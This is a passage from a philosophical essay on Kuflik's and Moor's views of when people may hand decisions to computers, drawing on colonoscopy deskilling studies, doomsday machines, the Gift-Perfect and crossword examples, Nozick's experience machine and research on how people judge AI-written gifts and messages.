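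This does not prove that the AI caused the fall, because the study compared two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below their unassisted rate before AI was introduced. Either their own contribution had declined considerably, or something else about those months lowered detection rates both with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the finding an early signal. Science Media Centre España's *The use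 of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

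| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The result is weaker for the inexperienced group, since some of its members did few examinations in the last phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

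Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. So a loss of skill might fade once the computer is gone. This matters for Kuflik's argument because people have to review a computer while they still rely on it, as the Polish endoscopists did. If they then stop using it, somebody has to take the work back, and the Norwegian result suggests that endoscopists could.

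Neither study tested people's skill at reviewing a computer, which they can keep even after losing the skill the computer has taken over. Budzyń and colleagues detected the Polish decline by comparing records, much as Kuflik's periodic reviewer would, without having to spot any polyps themselves. But somebody has to know what a good record looks like. It is therefore safer to treat Kuflik's second premise as a duty than to assume it holds. People who hand over a task should make sure that someone keeps the skill to judge it, perhaps by doing part of the work without the computer.

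### Commitments that cannot be undone

People who can review a computer may still have reason to give up that ability. Kuflik says that a person can rationally decide to stop deliberating, though ordinarily she could change her mind later. Some irrevocable commitments also seem rational. For example, a mother may put money for her child into an irrevocable trust to protect it from her own future debts. Even then, a court can remove a trustee who steals, so somebody can still review the arrangement.

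Philosophers usually discuss the extreme case of people who sell themselves into slavery. *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) reports that John Stuart Mill and Gerald Dworkin explained why this is wrong by appealing to the value of freedom. Sneddon thinks they misunderstood the problem, because freedom is a means and not a central value in itself. If he is right, losing freedom does not by itself make every irrevocable commitment unreasonable, since some might serve a person's ends better than staying free. Kuflik can appeal to answerability instead. Someone who permanently hands over a safety-critical task to a computer still has to answer for the harm the computer does to others, and she has made herself unable to stop it.

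A harder case for Kuflik is the doomsday machine, which would launch a country's nuclear weapons automatically after an attack. He promises early in the paper to apply his view to such machines, but he discusses them only in note 34. Once an attack has destroyed a country, its surviving leaders gain little by killing millions of people in return, so an enemy might attack in the hope that they wouldn't retaliate. A machine that nobody can stop is meant to deter that enemy by taking the choice away from the leaders.

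The note concerns a 1994 article in the *New York Times* by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel in Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces. He was answering an allegation that Russia had a secret computerised system able to fire its arsenal after its top commanders were dead. He replied that a special crew deep underground held the power to strike back, subject to a three-point system of checks and balances. Kuflik thinks Yarynich was right to be uncomfortable with a computerised weapons system "beyond all human reconsideration", but he does not answer the case for deterrence.

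His distinction between override and oversight provides most of an answer. Deterrence requires that nobody be able to stop the machine after an attack has begun, but it allows the government to dismantle the machine in peacetime. An enemy planning an attack might first try to force the government to dismantle it, so the government could build it to take a year to dismantle. A country could then give up situational override while keeping background oversight.

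A government would have good reason to keep the power to reverse the delegation. In 1960 a warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack, and a machine that acted on that warning would have started a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doomsday machine cuts the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that its builders put the chance of a launch on a false alarm at 0.5 in 1,000. The total chance of nuclear war then falls from 2 to 1.5 in 1,000. But if the true chance of a false launch is 2 in 1,000, the total rises to 3. Nobody could measure the chance of so rare an event in advance, and a government that later learned the true figure would want to be able to act on it.

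### Where Kuflik and Moor part

Moor considers and rejects three rules for limiting computers' decisions. The first is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer that decided which shoe a person put on first would be a pointless intrusion, but one that made much better medical decisions could save enough lives to outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves. Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replies that some factory work and long space journeys are so dull or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of competence.

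Moor also rejects the rule that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. He thinks there would be a persuasive case for removing the override if human drivers killed tens of thousands of people, computers drove much more safely, and accidents soared whenever people overrode the computers.

Moor thinks people should generally use computers wherever doing so best serves their values, but that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them. People judge everything else by those goals, so they would have no further standard for judging a change in them. Moor thinks this exception restricts computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. He seems to underestimate the restriction, since a program that trades a driver's time against a pedestrian's safety already applies a priority among values, and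 somebody has to make sure that people chose it.

Kuflik says that Moor's position is "tantamount to" his own, because Moor also gives people a "continuing responsibility" to ask how competent a computer is and why they should prefer it to a human. They do not disagree about the car example, since Kuflik also allows people to give up situational override in rare cases. He says that if they differ, it is because he argues from the nature of autonomous agency and Moor from the danger that computers will dehumanise life. But they agree more than this suggests, because Moor's stated reason is close to Kuflik's own: computers are not morally or legally responsible for their decisions, so people must be.

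But Moor also thinks general rules should give way when breaking them has far better consequences, and review could make things worse. Imagine a country where computers drive all the cars and ministers can suspend the system. Once every five years, they suspend a sound system after a horrifying but unrepresentative crash, and 500 extra people die because humans are driving again. Once every 50 years, a review catches a real fault and saves 2,000 lives. On these invented numbers, the power of review causes an average of 100 deaths a year and prevents 40. Moor's method therefore favours putting the system beyond the ministers' reach, which Kuflik's principle forbids.

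Better procedures might remove the conflict. If ministers had to wait for an independent panel to examine the accident statistics, mistaken suspensions might fall to one every 25 years. They would cause an average of 20 deaths a year, and review would again save more lives than it lost. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that companies will need less and less oversight by their directors as machines come to outperform people, including at monitoring, and notes that some commentators already think human oversight creates more problems than benefits. But directors who let a machine do the monitoring have not abdicated as long as they can replace it.

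Kuflik and Moor disagree only if no reform works. Kuflik would then have to accept 60 extra deaths a year so that the country kept control of its own arrangements, and his account of autonomy does not seem strong enough to justify that. He could better reply that the figures are estimates. New software or new roads could make faults more common, and a country that had given up the power to revoke the delegation could not respond. That is a good reason to keep the power in almost any real case, but it appeals to consequences, so Moor could give it too.

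## Activities to keep for oneself, and machines morally better than people

Kuflik argues that reliability does not settle whether to use a computer, even where people could review it properly. A less reliable computer may be the better choice if the work is tedious and mistakes would not seriously affect anyone's life or health. Mental work can be as deadening as physical work, so automating it may be "the most humane policy". For example, a museum might reasonably use a program to file its old receipts and spare a clerk the tedium, even if the program misfiled one in fifty and the clerk only one in a hundred.

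A more reliable computer can also be the wrong choice, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

### Gift-Perfect and the crossword

Kuflik imagines a system called Gift-Perfect, which stores information about the people its owner loves. The owner only has to type "birthday gift for Mom", and the system works out what her mother lacks and would enjoy, orders it and pays from the owner's bank account. Her mother gets a present she likes, but Kuflik thinks much of the point of giving would be lost, because a gift also expresses care, and it can do this only if the giver has put something of herself into it.

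Kuflik says that effort in choosing a gift matters only to the extent that it reflects a sincere desire to relate to the other person's situation and state of mind. He describes a man who, without thinking about the recipient, goes to great lengths to find a gift that he would like himself but that has no connection with her good.

Results matter too. In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Kuflik points out that if results didn't matter at all, the story would lose most of its sadness. It would be like the comic routine of Alphonse and Gaston, who each politely insist that the other go through the door first, so neither gets through.

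Kuflik's other case is a computer that solves crosswords faster and more accurately than its owner. Letting it solve them would defeat the purpose, because people do crosswords for the fun of working them out.

The two cases involve different reasons for doing something oneself. A crossword solver who relies on a program loses the use of her own faculties, while a daughter who lets Gift-Perfect choose her mother's present loses a way of connecting with her mother. If the daughter has noticed that her mother's hands are always cold, she can still let a program find the warmest gloves, because she has already done the thinking that matters. A solver who lets a program answer half the clues has given up half the puzzle. This reduces only her own enjoyment, whereas Gift-Perfect also deprives the mother of her daughter's attention.

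Neither reason is specific to computers. A secretary who chose the present, or a brother who filled in the crossword, would spoil the activity as much as a computer would. Kuflik suggests that Moor had something like the gift case in mind when he warned that computers might dehumanise life.

Kuflik concludes that to live with meaning and purpose people need, "at least to some extent", to use their own faculties and connect with others. This is plausible, but it leaves open which activities they should keep for themselves. Someone could leave crosswords to a computer and play the piano instead, and a son could use Gift-Perfect and spend the afternoon he saved with his mother.

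### The experience machine

Kuflik compares his cases with Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, in which a machine can give a person any experience she wants. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library. While she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, she doesn't know she is there, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend.

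Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug into the experience machine for life, and he gives three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

People who find the machine disturbing discover how much they value real activities. Kuflik thinks people can similarly learn how much they care about taking part themselves and connecting with one another by asking which activities to hand over to computers.

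The comparison is imperfect because Gift-Perfect creates no illusion. The mother and her gloves are real, and the daughter knows who chose them. Nozick briefly mentions a closer parallel, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He says the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us", which is very close to Kuflik's complaint.

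Later experiments suggest caution about such reactions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in a study by Weijers refused to plug in. But when De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected, only 13 per cent chose to leave for reality. The usual explanation is that people prefer whatever they take to be their present situation. Weijers tried to reduce this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine.

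Dislike of Gift-Perfect could have the same source. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine a society that had always used the system, and then asking whether they would want to start choosing presents themselves.

### Whether the cases refute outcome-based ethics

Kuflik uses the cases to argue against consequentialism, the view that what is right depends only on consequences. If Gift-Perfect finds at least as good a present as the daughter would, and saves her time, a consequentialist seems bound to recommend it. Yet she has a good reason to choose the present herself. Kuflik infers that it can matter how an outcome comes about and who brings it about. In his abstract he cautiously presents this as a way of "testing" consequentialism, but by the end of the paper he writes of the "implausibility" of any thoroughly consequentialist morality.

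A consequentialist can reply that the outcomes differ, because in one the mother has gloves her daughter chose and in the other she has gloves a program chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines an action's overall consequences to include the action itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, some consequentialists think that friendship, love, freedom or knowledge, and not only pleasure, has value of its own. A consequentialist of this kind can count the daughter's involvement and conclude that she should do her own shopping.

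This reply seems right. Kuflik writes of "end-state or consequentialist" views as if they were the same, but his cases refute only theories on which the final state matters and how it came about does not. They also show that it is a mistake, and one more common than any philosophical theory, to choose between a person and a computer by comparing only what each produces.

His phrase "by whom" may support a further objection. Suppose a charity promises to persuade two strangers to choose their own mothers' presents if the daughter lets Gift-Perfect choose her mother's. A consequentialist who values personally chosen gifts equally, whoever gives them, would tell her to accept, since two such gifts are better than one. She might reasonably refuse because she cares about her relationship with her own mother.

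Some consequentialists can accept the daughter's refusal. In agent-relative consequentialism, as PhilPapers' *Agent-neutral and agent-relative consequentialism* explains, outcomes may rank differently for each agent, so she can give her own gift extra weight. Some philosophers would not call this consequentialism. Others argue that any plausible moral theory could be put in consequentialist form, which would make the label mean little. Kuflik's remaining point is that a good theory must leave room for a person's special concern with her own part in her relationships.

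### How people judge gifts and messages made with AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people care who wrote a message when the words stay the same. Each of their 647 American participants imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you message from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a job or feedback on a project. The researchers had generated all four with ChatGPT and edited them lightly. They told participants different things about the email's origin, then asked them to rate Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness.

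The table gives the average ratings on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean a better impression.

| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote the whole message | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |

The gap between the first two groups was very large, at 1.69 standard deviations. One participant who learned that a chatbot had written the message said he would have been "very upset and hurt" that Alex had not taken the time to thank him personally. But participants who learned nothing about the message's origin rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word, even though 46 per cent of the whole sample had used a chatbot for their own messages in the previous two weeks.

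So people care how a message came about, at least when someone tells them, but this doesn't show that they are right to care. Kuflik's claim implies that something is missing even if the friend never finds out, and ratings of an imaginary sender cannot test that.

*Gift Giving with AI Assistant* (Ioku and Watamura, 2026) comes closer to his example. In this study of 567 participants, recipients felt less grateful when they knew that AI, rather than a human, had recommended the present. This was true of both close friends and acquaintances. The result only partly fits Kuflik's view. The giver had outside help in both cases, so the recipients objected to AI in particular, while Kuflik thinks it would be just as bad to leave the choice to another person. Perhaps the recipients assumed that a giver who asked a friend for advice had talked about them and given them more thought.

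Other research supports his claim that effort matters because of what it reveals. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six preregistered studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged AI users most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for computer code and schedules. They inferred that someone who had AI write a personal message cared less about it, even if he was open about using AI.

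In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study, however, most participants saw another person's use of AI in their relationship as a sign of genuine effort. One woman almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to communicate with her. The mother in the study used the chatbot to get closer to her daughter, whereas Gift-Perfect lets its owner avoid thinking about her mother at all.

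These findings describe current attitudes, but attitudes matter more for gifts than for most moral questions, because a gift cannot convey care if the recipient takes it as a sign of indifference. If customs changed, people might come to accept a gift from Gift-Perfect as they now accept a printed greeting card, but the owner would still not have thought about her mother.

### Lenman on the human contribution

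Kuflik focuses mainly on what people should do for themselves. James Lenman's *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001) also asks whether it matters who made the things people receive. In his story, machines take over composing, science, conversation and sex, one after another, until people stop having children. In the year 3000, visitors from another planet find an empty Earth where machines are still writing symphonies.

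Conversation is his clearest case. A computer could say all the right things about a friend's pay rise without being pleased for her. It might tell stories of misadventures from a youth it never had. Someone who enjoyed talking to it without knowing it was a computer would have been tricked.

Lenman thinks literature is like conversation, because a writer wants readers to respond to what she cares about. He asks how interested people would be in a superb new poem if the machine that wrote it could produce a thousand more in a few minutes. The poem might move them, but a synthesised mating call can also move a bird, even though "these are not the sounds it needs to hear".

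An imaginary objector grants all this but says a car is just a car, so the buyer has no reason to care whether people or robots built it. Lenman answers with an extended family that produces only meals. As its methods improve and it needs less labour, it can either let some members stop working while the others carry on as before, or shorten everyone's hours. Even if everybody gets the same food, Lenman thinks shortening everyone's hours is better, because people respect themselves and one another partly for contributing. Similarly, the only guest who brings no dish to a dinner party may feel uncomfortable.

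He extends this to a whole economy by treating everything a person consumes in a lifetime, including the car, as one large meal. It then matters whether everyone had some share in producing the goods they all consume, and it matters little whether people built that particular car.

The dinner party supports only part of this conclusion. The guest feels uncomfortable because everybody else brought something. If machines cooked for the whole party, nobody would stand out. Lenman's comparison therefore counts more against an economy in which some people work and others have no chance to than against one in which nobody needs to work. His argument against the second kind of economy is that people need to be of use to others. He allows that some could get along without a job if they had enough else in their lives, and they could still be useful as parents or friends.

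Lenman agrees with Kuflik that it would be silly to romanticise grim work. But he would also ask whether the museum clerk gets shorter hours or loses his only share in the work when the program takes over the filing.

### Machines that are morally better than people

Lenman assumes that the machines in his story are not people in their own right. In his epilogue, Kuflik considers what would follow if they were, and imagines two futures. In the first, robots are more accurate and reliable than people at every technically demanding task, but they remain "super-tools". People would still keep many activities for themselves, for the reasons that the gift and the crossword illustrate.

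In the second future, machines can hope, fear, love and care, and they unfailingly do what is just and kind. Kuflik considers that people might respond by withdrawing and leaving the world to their moral superiors, or by serving the machines faithfully, as many believers serve a god they take to be wise and loving. He doubts that either response fits what morality is about. Perhaps, he suggests, a decent person's task is simply to live her own life as honestly, justly and kindly as she can, and to encourage the same capacity in anyone else who has it, rather than to produce perfect beings who perform perfect deeds.

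In note 39 Kuflik considers the objection that people would only be trusting the machines, not serving them. He replies that people in his scenario revere the machines as the ultimate authority on everything that matters, so in a sense they would be obeying the machines, not just taking their advice. But this is true only because of how he describes the scenario. People could instead consult the machines, ask for their reasons and usually follow their advice while remaining ready to question it. His own account of autonomy allows this kind of deference.

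Kuflik suggests an answer in the epilogue but doesn't really argue for it. He introduces his doubts with "I wonder" and his alternative with "It is just possible". The crossword example doesn't support his answer, because a moral mistake, unlike a badly solved puzzle, may harm someone else. If a wiser being could tell a person how to avoid such a mistake, the person would need a better reason to ignore the advice than a wish to work things out for herself.

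Kuflik could have made a stronger case against unconditional obedience by drawing on his argument for background oversight. He stipulates that the machines in the epilogue are unfailingly good, but the people living with them could not be sure of that, so they would have reason to keep checking.
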